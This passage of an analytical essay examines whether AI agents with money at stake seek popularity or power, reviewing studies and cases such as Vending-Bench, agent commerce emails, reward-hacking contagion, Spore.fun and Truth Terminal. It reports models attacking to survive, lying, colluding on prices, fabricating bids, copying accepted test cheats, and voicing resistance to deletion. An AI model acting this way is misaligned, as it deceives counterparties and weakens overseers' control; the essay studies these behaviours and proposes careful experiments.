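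Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 50% to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. The rates are all multiples of a sixth, so there were probably six trials for each model and prompt, and GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect and six attacks fell at random among the twelve trials, a drop at least that large would happen about 4% of the time. This result would be suggestive if only one model had been tested, but it is weaker evidence because eight were tested.

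The researchers interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks in the original version reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could at least as easily be evidence against one, because a stable drive to survive shouldn't depend so heavily on one sentence about the setting. A model that continues the story in its prompt might well kill when the story is about starvation and attack less when it is about a game. Changing "attack and kill" to "attack" made little difference in early trials, so that phrase probably isn't the cause. A better test would have agents lose points and leave the grid, without any mention of death.

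Another experiment gave the agents a task, to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. All but one of the models always complied when the route was safe. When the only route crossed poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went ahead in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time.

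The order may have been impossible to carry out, so what looks like self-preservation overriding it may be something else. The models that always complied got an average of 6.7 squares north, about half the distance they covered on the safe route, so they seem to have died on the way. Even an agent that wants only the treasure has no reason to walk into poison that will kill it before it arrives. An experiment that separates wanting the treasure from wanting to survive would have to let the agent reach the treasure and then die.

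### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models can stay coherent over a long job made of simple tasks by having them run a simulated vending machine business for money. The startup Andon Labs later built a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as a full simulated year of orders, pricing, fees and negotiations, some with adversarial suppliers. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance at the end of the year.

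In Vending-Bench, the models' whole task is to earn money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) had deceived others and sought power to win. Opus 4.8 made less money. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception. Two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had moved back toward the older models' behavior.

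Claude Opus 5 then set a record in July with a balance of $11,182. The Japanese site TechFeed explains that this figure is an average over five runs in which the model worked alone. In a separate contest against other models, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. News reports tend to confuse the two results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the record balance as the outcome of competitive operation, during which the model fabricated supplier bids.

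Obedience explains much of this behavior, since telling a model to do whatever it takes comes close to giving it permission. But obedience can't explain why Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it on the same benchmark. Something about the models must differ, and Andon Labs blames training environments that reward bad behavior. The models may differ only in how literally they take an order or how firmly they keep to other rules while carrying it out, so the result isn't evidence of a drive to get rich. Rerunning the benchmark with a prompt that asks for honest profit would help distinguish these explanations.

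### Who lies when money runs short

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied the competitive version of the benchmark with a milder prompt, which told agents to run the business profitably and gave no instruction about honesty or collusion. Each agent started with $500 and owed a $2 daily fee. The simulation shut down any agent that failed to pay for ten days in a row. This setup is probably the closest laboratory counterpart to deployed agents that pay for their own computing.

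The data cover 13 models, 20 simulated years and 2,583 emails between agents. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. When they used models from two other companies as judges, the figures were 11.5% and 10.4%. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6, under the name Charlie Downs, invited a competitor to sell standard items at $2.50 and water at $3.

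About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims. Many were about past payments, which the agents could have checked in their bank records. Agents made 73% of the 137 false payment claims within a simulated day of reading those records, which could be lying or poor use of information they had just seen. Reasoning summaries were available for 218 flagged emails. They confirmed a misaligned intention in 33, mostly cases of collusion, and in none of the 131 with false claims. These are minimum figures because the summaries leave things out.

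Li and colleagues found no sign that agents became more dishonest when revenue was falling, as would be expected if the fear of going broke made them dishonest, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Low stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by a factor of 1.58. Having recently received a misaligned email from the same competitor raised the odds by a factor of 1.65, which would increase an agent's chance of sending one from 10% to about 15.5%.

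These findings are correlations in the simulation's records. Every agent faced the same shutdown rule, so the study can't show whether the rule made agents less honest. Testing that would require a comparison group of agents that could run up debts without being shut down. Tracking cash reserves as well as revenue would also help, because an agent with $5,000 in the bank can bring in very little revenue in a week without coming close to shutdown.

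### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

A dishonest email may lead to a dishonest reply by making deception seem normal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests a similar influence with much better controls. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a test that wrongly rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

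Working alone, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared file of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models also cheated far more after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

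A teammate's cheat gives other agents working code as well as a sign of approval, so Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the label. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying dropped from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even after approval was withdrawn. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

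Approval could also lead agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

The habit of cheating faded quickly. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. Among fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated. In a separate experiment, a cheat spread through networks of 256 agents, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid never changed the models' weights, so whatever the agents had picked up was in the text they were reading.

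That makes the study relevant to popularity. If an agent's memory or feed shows a rival's boast next to thousands of likes, the agent has an example to copy and a sign that people approve of it. It could start boasting without any training or any money of its own. But Vaid's agents wrote code, had no audience, and were rewarded only with a passing result, so we don't know whether votes on a site like Moltbook would have the same effect as the "accepted" label.

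### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only whether an agent has a stake in its own popularity. El and Zou rewarded models for approval but gave them nothing to own. The vending agents had money, but it came from selling snacks. Vaid's label experiments are a good template for an experiment that does, because two groups of agents saw the same thing except for one detail.

Suppose an agent runs an account that summarizes new medical research, and it has been assigned to be accurate. Researchers set up many copies with the same model, tools and followers. Every copy reads that there is a token named after the agent, whose price rises when the account becomes more popular. Every copy also has a wallet with $500 worth of tokens that it can spend. Half the copies hold the agent's own token, and the other half hold an unrelated project's token. Since both groups have read about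 the agent's token and have the same amount of money, a difference in behavior would have to come from the stake.

The researchers should begin with scripted replies, follower counts and prices that are identical for every copy. On a live site, one lucky post would change what a copy reads later, and after a week the two groups would differ in much more than their financial stake. The researchers could move to real audiences once they know whether the stake matters under controlled conditions.

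The researchers would need to measure self-promotion and power-seeking separately. For self-promotion, people who don't know which group a post came from could mark whether it draws attention to the agent or its token. For power-seeking, the copies would need opportunities unrelated to summarizing research, such as a spare server password or a setting that delays their shutdown. The researchers should also score the summaries for accuracy.

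Posts by the same copy aren't independent, so the sample size is the number of copies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10% of copies promote themselves without a stake and 15% do with one, detecting the difference would take about 680 copies per group. Power-seeking is probably rarer, and distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 copies per group. Both sample sizes are feasible, since one study has already used 20,111 agents.

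A few additions would show what causes any effect. The researchers can assign the tokens to the deployer instead, and if the agent promotes them just as much, it may be trying to help its deployer rather than enrich itself. They can also have the agent's tokens pay for its server, to test whether the prospect of being switched off strengthens the effect. They should repeat the test with several wordings, because one sentence about a game seems to have changed GPT-4o's behavior so much.

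Some copies should also have a clear rule against promoting the token. Without that rule, a model might reasonably assume that whoever gave it tokens wanted them advertised. If copies with a stake break the rule more often than copies without a stake, obedience is a poor explanation for the promotion.

To test for a learned drive, the researchers could train some copies on the posts an audience liked best and others on random posts. They would then delete every mention of the token and the wallet and give all the copies the same new account to run. If the copies trained on popular posts still promoted themselves more than the others did, the habit would be in their weights.

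## A field experiment: Spore.fun agents that reproduced if their token rose

Spore.fun gave AI agents a stake in their own popularity, with real traders and real money. Each agent launched a token, paid for its servers with the proceeds and could reproduce only if the token became valuable enough. Marvin Tong, a founder of Phala Network, started the experiment with a team from the company on December 25, 2024. Phala rents out computing power inside trusted execution environments, the sealed processors described earlier.

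Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, hoped that evolution would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and reasoned that an agent's "DNA" must be strong if the agent made money. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, approached the project from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. Digital organisms in older simulations, such as Tierra and Avida, evolved new behaviors for a while and then stopped. Hu and Rong wanted to know whether agents exposed to the open internet would keep producing new ones. In their case study, they therefore reported many unexpected events but little about how much the agents promoted themselves.

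### The rules

The agents ran on Eliza, open-source software from the ai16z project. A new agent created its token on Pump.fun, opened an account on X and began posting memes, price announcements and replies. Self-promotion was part of the design from the start, so finding it in later agents wouldn't show that it had evolved.

0xjs, who covered the launch for the Chinese outlet Jinse Finance, reports that each agent bought 10.1% of its own token's supply, gave 0.1% to ai16z's fund and kept the other 10% to pay for its servers. Once the token's fully diluted valuation reached $500,000, the agent sold 10 SOL worth of its tokens to pay for offspring. Each child then gave 5% of its own token to its parent, so parents also had a stake in their children's popularity. Phala had a stake in every agent's popularity, because every agent that stayed online rented Phala's servers.

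The rules required an agent to delete itself if it did not reach the $500,000 mark within a time limit that Hu and Rong give as around 14 days. Any money it had left went to a shared treasury.

Each child inherited a "genome", a file of settings that governed the parent's behavior. The software copied this file and randomly changed some of the settings, such as how often the agent posted, how its prompts were written or how much trading money it required. Phala Network's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) also lists personality and strategies among the inherited traits. All the agents used the same language model, so no child could inherit different weights. Hu and Rong don't say whether children received their parent's memories.

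A description from the project's second week, in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025), differs on several points. In this account, a successful agent had two children, and the parent's token holders voted on the children's traits. An agent died when its valuation fell below a certain level, and its remaining money went to its parent. If token holders chose the children's traits, they were acting as breeders, and an increase in self-promotion might simply reflect their votes.

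### Fourteen agents and one survivor

Hu and Rong followed the original agent on X from January to April 2025. They collected 946 original posts and 16,268 replies, about 143 a day combined. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on the Solana blockchain, and held two hour-long interviews with core developers.

The family grew quickly and then dwindled. The last column below shows the size of the next generation divided by the size of the current one.

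| Generation | Agents | Average number of children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

On May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market cap of $1.1 million, down from the $40 million that 0xjs reported six days after the launch. The agent's wallet was worth $114,072. If it still owned its original tenth of the token supply, those tokens would account for about $110,000 of that, so its savings were probably almost all in its own token, and it couldn't have sold all its tokens at the market price.

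A missed deadline can't explain every death. Adam and Eve had six children between them in generation two, so at least one parent must have reached $500,000 if the software followed the rule, but neither was running in May. They may have died under the version of the rules in which an agent dies if its valuation falls, run out of money for servers, or been switched off by a person. Hu and Rong don't give a cause of death for any agent, so it is impossible to tell which deaths the market caused.

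### Buyers who arrived before the agents had done much

Adam and Eve attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens existed. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" at the time. The two agents had hardly had a chance to promote themselves, and buyers knew them mainly as the first children of a famous agent.

Some of the fastest buyers were programs that traders call snipers. They watched the public wallets that paid for new launches and bought a child's token in the same block (batch of transactions) in which it appeared. Under Pump.fun's pricing formula, ignoring fees, an agent pays about 3.1 SOL for the first 10.1% of the supply. A sniper who follows immediately with 10 SOL gets another 22.5% and raises the price by 70% for the next buyer. If fans then push the price higher, the sniper can sell to them and take out the SOL that would have supported the token.

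In *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, Kamat (2026) examined 166,098 launches from two weeks in June 2026 and detected 1,012 groups of wallets that repeatedly appeared together among the first buyers, so Spore.fun's agents weren't special targets.

Spore.fun's developers responded with two fixes. The first spread the launch money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt ordinary buyers, presumably those who had picked one of the other six, and they complained of a "pre-announced rug". A rug, or rug pull, is a scam in which a project's creators take the buyers' money and abandon the token. In the second, the agent created candidates one at a time, watched who bought them and dropped any that looked suspicious. It published the token's address only when the buying seemed natural.

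Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey. The snipers did behave like predators, but people wrote the defenses, and no agent inherited a better defense from a surviving parent.

Their account of the snipers also contradicts itself. They write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but by their own count generation one is the original agent, the only one that survived. The early report by 0xjs supports this count, since it lists three agents in two generations after six days. "Generation 1" here most likely means the first version of the launch procedure, because Hu and Rong go on to call the two repairs the "Generation 2 patch" and the "Generation 3 solution". If so, snipers ruined some early attempts to launch children, and the family tree leaves those attempts out. Hu and Rong don't confirm this or say how many attempts failed, which is a serious gap in a study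 of who survives.

### Insults planted in memory

The agents stored every mention, reply and quotation of their posts, and these memories influenced what they wrote later. Trolls worked out that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it many times. The sealed processor keeps outsiders from altering an agent's files, but it did nothing to stop the trolls, who only had to talk to the agent.

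Token holders could do the same thing with praise. If 200 of them tell an agent that its token is going to the moon, the agent may start to say so too. A count of its promotional posts would then partly measure how often holders had repeated the slogan. This could happen without selection, or even a setting in the genome that favors promotion. The habit would also be hard to pass on if children started with empty memories.

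### Adam and Eve disagree about people

Adam and Eve had identical code, but they responded differently when a developer proposed giving their offspring "community DNA", meaning traits suggested by people. Eve welcomed the proposal, while Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants.

Adam's post is the closest thing in the case study to an agent rejecting human influence. Hu and Rong call the episode "emergent self-determination", but their explanation is more modest. The agents shared a language model and a genome and differed only in their memories, so the disagreement must have come from what each had read and stored. On that account, a language model produced Adam's post from a particular collection of replies. The post doesn't show that Adam had a lasting goal of keeping people out.

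The two agents might have disagreed even with the same memories. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one agent can give opposite answers to the same question. Someone with copies of both agents could test this by asking each of them 100 times, then swapping their memories and asking again. If the hostility moved with the memories, that would support Hu and Rong's explanation. If each agent was hostile about half the time, the disagreement was probably due to chance.

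Hu and Rong write that two weeks of separate experience produced the split, but it must have happened faster. Tong wrote a memo about it on X, and the memo's post number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to December 31, 2024, six days after Spore.fun opened. Because the agents had less time to diverge, it is somewhat more plausible that their two answers differed by chance.

In a memo, Tong turned the disagreement into policy. Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun without protection from snipers, in a "fast, brutal, merciless" contest with a few spectacular winners. Eve's would accept people's proposals, limit how much any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of their money for trading, running costs and payments to the parent. A person therefore made Adam's sentence a rule for its descendants, whatever led Adam to write it.

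### Did the market select for self-promotion?

Spore.fun's designers tried to build in all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection: variation, unequal copying and resemblance between copies and originals.

The first condition was already doubtful in generation two. The rules called for random changes in every child, but Hu and Rong describe Adam and Eve as having the same genetic code. If one of them left more children than the other, an inherited setting can't have been the reason. Later children may have differed more, but they don't report any agent's settings.

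Hu and Rong also can't show that self-promotion led to offspring. All 17,214 posts came from the original agent, and collection began in January, when Adam and Eve already existed. The sample omits the agent's posts from the days when its token first passed $500,000, which might help explain its success. Hu and Rong don't report what share of the posts promoted the token. The large number of replies shows that the agent was active, but not that it was promoting its token.

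The descendants did very well by Pump.fun's standards. At least three of the 13 had children, since generations two, three and four must each contain a parent, and the rules required a parent's token to reach $500,000 first. Only about one in 150 tokens created on the site in September 2025 graduated, which happens at about $69,000. Good posts might explain some of this gap, but all 13 also belonged to a project that traders were already watching, at a time when they were eager to buy anything connected with AI agents.

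Hype explains the early success of Adam and Eve better than their own efforts do, because the money came before those efforts. 0xjs called Spore mainly a hype token even while its price was high. Hu and Rong conclude that hype was "a more powerful, albeit volatile, fitness gradient" than any trait in the agents' original design. The speed of the buying supports this conclusion, but they didn't measure the traits, so they can't say how much weaker the traits' effect was, or whether there was any.

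Luck would be hard to rule out even with perfect records. Suppose six of the 13 descendants promoted themselves heavily and five of the 13 had children. If promotion made no difference, at least four of the five parents would still be heavy promoters about 9% of the time. The result would be convincing only if all five parents were heavy promoters, which would happen by chance about once in 200 tries. Related agents also tend to share an audience, so these 13 provide less evidence than 13 unrelated agents would.

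The third condition, resemblance, is the least documented. Copying a settings file should make a child behave somewhat like its parent, but nobody compared their posts. Najarro and colleagues correctly describe inheritance and mutation as explicit parts of Spore.fun's design, but that doesn't show how strongly any habit passed from one agent to the next.

### How much the developers decided

The repairs to the launch procedure protected agents regardless of their settings. In the Price equation, changes that developers make to the copies count as editing, not selection. The repairs also affected which children existed. A candidate token survived if few snipers bought it in its first moments, when its agent had barely posted, so survival depended on buying patterns rather than the agent's personality.

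It is unknown how many agents the repairs saved. Hu and Rong consider them crucial to the later generations, but worry that an experiment that needs this much help resembles a dangerous terrarium more than the wild. The generations after the repairs had fewer children per agent, but that doesn't show that the repairs failed, because enthusiasm for memecoins was fading at the same time and there might have been no children without the repairs.

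The developers also kept a kill switch that could stop any agent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Phala Network's report that the agents were "entirely independent of human intervention". X's limits on automated accounts could also stop them from posting. The sealed processor gave an agent control over its private keys, but several people and companies could still stop it from operating.

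All this makes the experiment a poor test of power-seeking. The designers told the agents to make money and pay for their own servers, so a full wallet is a sign that an agent was doing its assigned task. Power-seeking would have meant going further, such as by hiding money from the treasury or blocking the self-destruct rule, and Hu and Rong report nothing of the kind. That is mildly reassuring, but if ordinary code carried out the deletions, the language model may never have had the chance to resist one. The original agent's survival doesn't count as resistance either, since its token was still worth more than twice the required amount.

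Hu and Rong reject the idea that the agents feared death. In their view, the drive to survive consisted of carrying out the programmed life cycle, and "pain" was at most a name for a failure signal, such as running short of money for computing.

### What became of the project

The token kept falling. FXEmpire's *Spore (SPORE) Profile & Statistics* lists a price of about $0.00015 on May 9, probably in 2026. At that price, the full supply of a billion tokens was worth about $149,000, less than a third of what an agent once needed to reproduce and more than 99% below the first week's $40 million. The agent could still be running, because Phala can choose to host it for free.

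Phala has turned to selling private computing to businesses. In its review of 2025, Phala mentions Spore only among its partnerships, once for appearing on Holoworld's agent launch site and once for a plan to let Spore agents take part in another company's network. Phala reports no new generations of Spore agents in the review.

### What a better record would contain

Much of what is missing is ordinary record-keeping. Besides the lineage records that Rana and Singh propose, the operators would save all of each agent's posts and the time and cause of its shutdown. They would keep the same records for failed launches and log every change a person made to the system.

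With those records, a researcher could use a formula that animal breeders rely on:

R = b × S

S is the average rate of self-promotion among the agents that became parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for their whole generation. The slope b is the fraction of a parent's difference that shows up in its children, and R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. Spore.fun provides neither S nor b, so the numbers here are hypothetical. If a generation promotes its tokens in 20% of posts, the agents that become parents do so in 26%, and b is 0.5, the next generation should average 23%. If b is zero, the average stays at 20% no matter how many children the heavier promoters have.

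Like the Price equation, this formula doesn't show whether promotion caused the success. To find out, the operators could flip a coin each morning to decide whether an agent may mention its token that day, then compare trading on the two kinds of days. If trading is the same on both, promotion doesn't increase it, at least in the short run.

They would also need a comparison group in which reproduction didn't depend on the market. Agents in half the family lines would reproduce when their token reached the threshold, while a lottery would choose the parents in the other half, with the same number of births. A new trend on X or a fix by the developers would affect both halves, so if self-promotion rose more in the market lines, selection would be the best explanation.

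Such a study would have to be large. If the average share of promotional posts typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one line to another, then detecting a 3-point difference between the halves, with an 80% chance of success, takes about

n = 15.7 × (10/3)² ≈ 174

lines in each half. Spore.fun had a single line, and the developers changed its rules partway through. Najarro and colleagues ask that results from this kind of experiment hold up when incidental details of the setup change, and a single run can't meet that standard.

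To find out whether selection favors power-seeking, researchers would need copies of agents from early and late generations. They could put both sets in the same simulated situation, where the model can change a setting to delay its deletion or move money to a wallet its operators don't see. If later generations did these things more often, but only in the market lines, that would be good evidence. Live records alone probably wouldn't be enough, because they would contain little trace of money that an agent had successfully hidden.

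A run of that size would also mean selling hundreds of new tokens to the public. Hu and Rong ask who is responsible for losses caused by an agent's descendants, and whether Spore.fun's buyers understood the risks. Using simulated traders would avoid putting the public at risk, but they might not chase hype the way Spore.fun's buyers did.

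## Case records: Truth Terminal and later agents with money at stake

Truth Terminal, the AI agent that set off the boom in agent tokens, had no rule like Spore.fun's that tied its future to a price. It posted on X for almost four months before its best-known token existed, so we can compare its behavior before and after its popularity was worth money. The comparison is rough because a person was choosing among its posts.

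### The training error behind the personality

Truth Terminal's maker, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. In March 2024 he set up an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and put the results on a website, Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires reports that in one of about 9,000 conversations, the two models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene picture from the early web.

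Ayrey next wanted a copy of himself that could keep the conversation with Claude going. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that Ayrey fine-tuned an open model, Llama 70B, on only about 500 megabytes of text. A mistake in his code oversampled the moments when Claude had refused his requests, so the copy learned mostly from Ayrey at his most provocative. The result was a crude, attention-seeking, teenage version of himself. It said that it didn't want him to delete it and that it wanted to get onto other computers.

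Truth Terminal sought attention from the start because of its training, but this isn't a case of training linking money to behavior, since nobody had scored the model on likes, followers or a price. Its talk of deletion also came before it had an audience. That talk resembles what the instrumental convergence argument predicts, but the training text may also explain it. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that this text included the Infinite Backrooms conversations, in which one of the models was steeped in ideas about self-awareness. A model trained on that material might talk about deletion without planning to prevent it.

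### A grant, and talk of a token

Ayrey gave the model an X account on June 17, 2024, according to Blockworks (Pirate Wires dates it to July). The account had a few dozen followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen found it. On July 8, Andreessen posted on X calling for the model's release, and by the next day he and the model had negotiated a grant.

According to Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, Truth Terminal asked Andreessen for $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to its model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security, "in case I get locked up". Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot also pitched him a token that people could buy only after engaging with it enough. Users began posting many replies to qualify, three months before any token existed.

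Truth Terminal's request for a reserve against being locked up fits the definition of power-seeking better than anything else on its record, because a joke account doesn't need one. The bot did get money, but Andreessen had started the conversation, and Blockworks' writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot toward him. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey. The bot accepted on the condition that it could go on making fart jokes and writing poetry.

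### A stranger launches GOAT

In the autumn of 2024, Truth Terminal began posting about a new species it called "Goatseus Maximus" and wrote that it would keep doing so until the species existed. On October 10, someone created a token with that name, GOAT for short, on Pump.fun.

An anonymous Pump.fun user inspired by the bot's posts launched GOAT, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) and a podcast note from Andreessen's own firm, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Truth Terminal*. A popular version of the story says the AI launched the coin itself. Protos traced how this version spread among crypto traders within days, and reported that Ayrey had said neither he nor the bot created GOAT. Some of the confusion persists in research. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) says that the agent received a wallet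 containing GOAT and raised its value through promotion. This omits the person who launched the token and gets the order of events wrong, since the wallet existed before it held any tokens. According to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an X user prompted the bot to set up a wallet, with human help, and other users then sent tokens to it.

Squiffs describes how the first buyers coaxed the bot into discussing GOAT. It soon wrote, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." The token's market cap had started at $4,000 and was $19 million when Squiffs reported the endorsement. It passed $300 million six days after launch and eventually reached $1.3 billion.

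GOAT's price still fell on some days despite the endorsement. On October 25, The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reported that GOAT had fallen nearly 17% in 24 hours and that Fartcoin, another token the bot had endorsed, had fallen over 30%. Another chatbot, Luna, also endorsed its own coin, which rose 8% over the same day.

### Who chose the posts and held the keys

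Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he didn't slip messages into its prompt, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Even if that is true, he could still have had a lot of control. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and he told Agnew that he selected among these continuations and steered toward the novel ones. Blockworks says that he also approved the posts. The Block described the bot as able to post without human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with Ayrey's own account.

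Ayrey's choice of branches can strongly affect how often the account promotes a token, so a count of published posts measures his taste as well as the model's tendencies. Suppose that 10% of the branches promote a token, and that Ayrey looks at eight before each post. The chance that at least one of the eight is promotional is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With the same model, the account could therefore promote the token in more than half of its posts if he liked such posts, or in none if he disliked them.

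One of Ayrey's remarks avoids this problem because it describes what the model wrote before he chose what to post. When users complained about the posts after GOAT's launch, he answered that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". His only alternative to posting coin promotion was therefore to post nothing. The Information's statement that the bot hyped GOAT without prompting from Ayrey is consistent with this, though traders were prompting it constantly.

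It is clearer who controlled the money. Ayrey said he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* noted that the bot couldn't sign transactions. Protos reported that he modified the bot's code and could shut it down at any time. Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website* reports that even a GOAT website Ayrey credited to the bot needed a person to complete two-factor authentication and then sort out a fault with the domain company.

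### Getting rich on gifts

By October 15 the bot's wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, or 0.19% of the one billion in existence, worth about $635,000. Ayrey disclosed a week or so later that he had 1.25 million (0.125%) and had never traded any. If GOAT's market cap rose by $100 million, the wallet would gain $193,000 on paper, Ayrey would gain $125,000, and everyone else would gain $99.7 million. Together, the other holders therefore had the strongest financial motive to make Truth Terminal talk about GOAT.

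People also sent Truth Terminal over 300 other tokens within two weeks, because traders who looked up its famous wallet would see them there. Blockworks called this cheap advertising. The strangest gift, SCOOP, began when fans searching the old Claude conversations found a passage describing a token, half of which should go to someone called Tim. They created the token and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The allocation was worth more than $7 million at one point and $4.4 million later that day. A different model had written the passage before Truth Terminal existed, so the bot's largest holding at the time did not come from any effort of its own to get rich.

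Ayrey had set up a foundation to hold the wallet's assets, and in January 2025 people began selling them. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and a finance committee accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the Fartcoin. They used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* puts the amount sold at 15 million Fartcoin and the value of the remaining Fartcoin at $7.4 million. The whole collection, by then more than 500 kinds of token, had a paper value of $43 million. Over $25 million of that was a single donated token called BORI, and selling that holding would probably have made its price collapse.

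People gave Truth Terminal the tokens and decided what to keep, so none of this looks like hoarding by the agent. Truth Terminal wrote about wanting its own data center, but after further work with Ayrey's research lab it also repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money, according to Pirate Wires. The offers are weak evidence of generosity because the bot had no way to transfer the money or hold on to it.

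Truth Terminal did have influence, however. Ayrey told Agnew that its humor had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf." The foundation was meant to shield Truth Terminal from outside interference and eventually make it autonomous. Truth Terminal, which had said it didn't want to be deleted, thus ended up with lawyers and a budget. We can't tell how much the pleading helped, because Ayrey might have done the same for any art project with $43 million attached to it.

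### Did the money cause the promotion?

Money can't explain how the promotion began. Truth Terminal was spreading its religion within weeks of joining X, and it named Goatseus Maximus before anyone could buy it. The order of events after the launch is less certain because Arkham doesn't date the first gift. The endorsement may have come shortly before or shortly after the wallet first held GOAT.

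Money may still have changed what the bot promoted and how much. It went from spreading a meme, among other crude obsessions, to only promoting the coin, most likely because traders had filled its mentions with the coin. This is the instruction route, in which text that the model reads changes what it writes, even though Ayrey never told it to advertise. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* quotes him as saying that the coin created "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". People felt that incentive, and it reached the model through the text they wrote.

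Two other details support this reading. Ayrey noticed that the bot's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter in a session, because it imitated what it saw there. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's crypto interactions, which provides a crude test of what drove its promotion. If promotional branches became rare while the wallet stayed full, the cause was the mentions rather than the holdings. Pirate Wires gives no counts from before and after the filter, though Ayrey may have them. Ayrey cut back the promotion even though he owned GOAT worth $490,000 in October and had a financial reason to leave it alone.

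### When buyers pay for autonomy

On October 20, 2024, Truth Terminal misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Traders decided that a person must be writing the posts and sold GOAT, which fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. Ayrey explained that language models also make typing errors when they imitate people who make them.

The memecoin had no earnings for a spelling mistake to affect, so the fall in price suggests that many buyers were paying for the belief that no human was involved. A stake in popularity therefore gives deployers a reason to hide their own part in what an agent does, which makes the public record less reliable about how much these agents did themselves. Outsiders can't easily check. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that when operators post an AI's output by hand, they may copy it faithfully, but nobody else can confirm that. The team's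 alternative was to lock an agent's passwords inside a trusted execution environment so that no person could post in its name.

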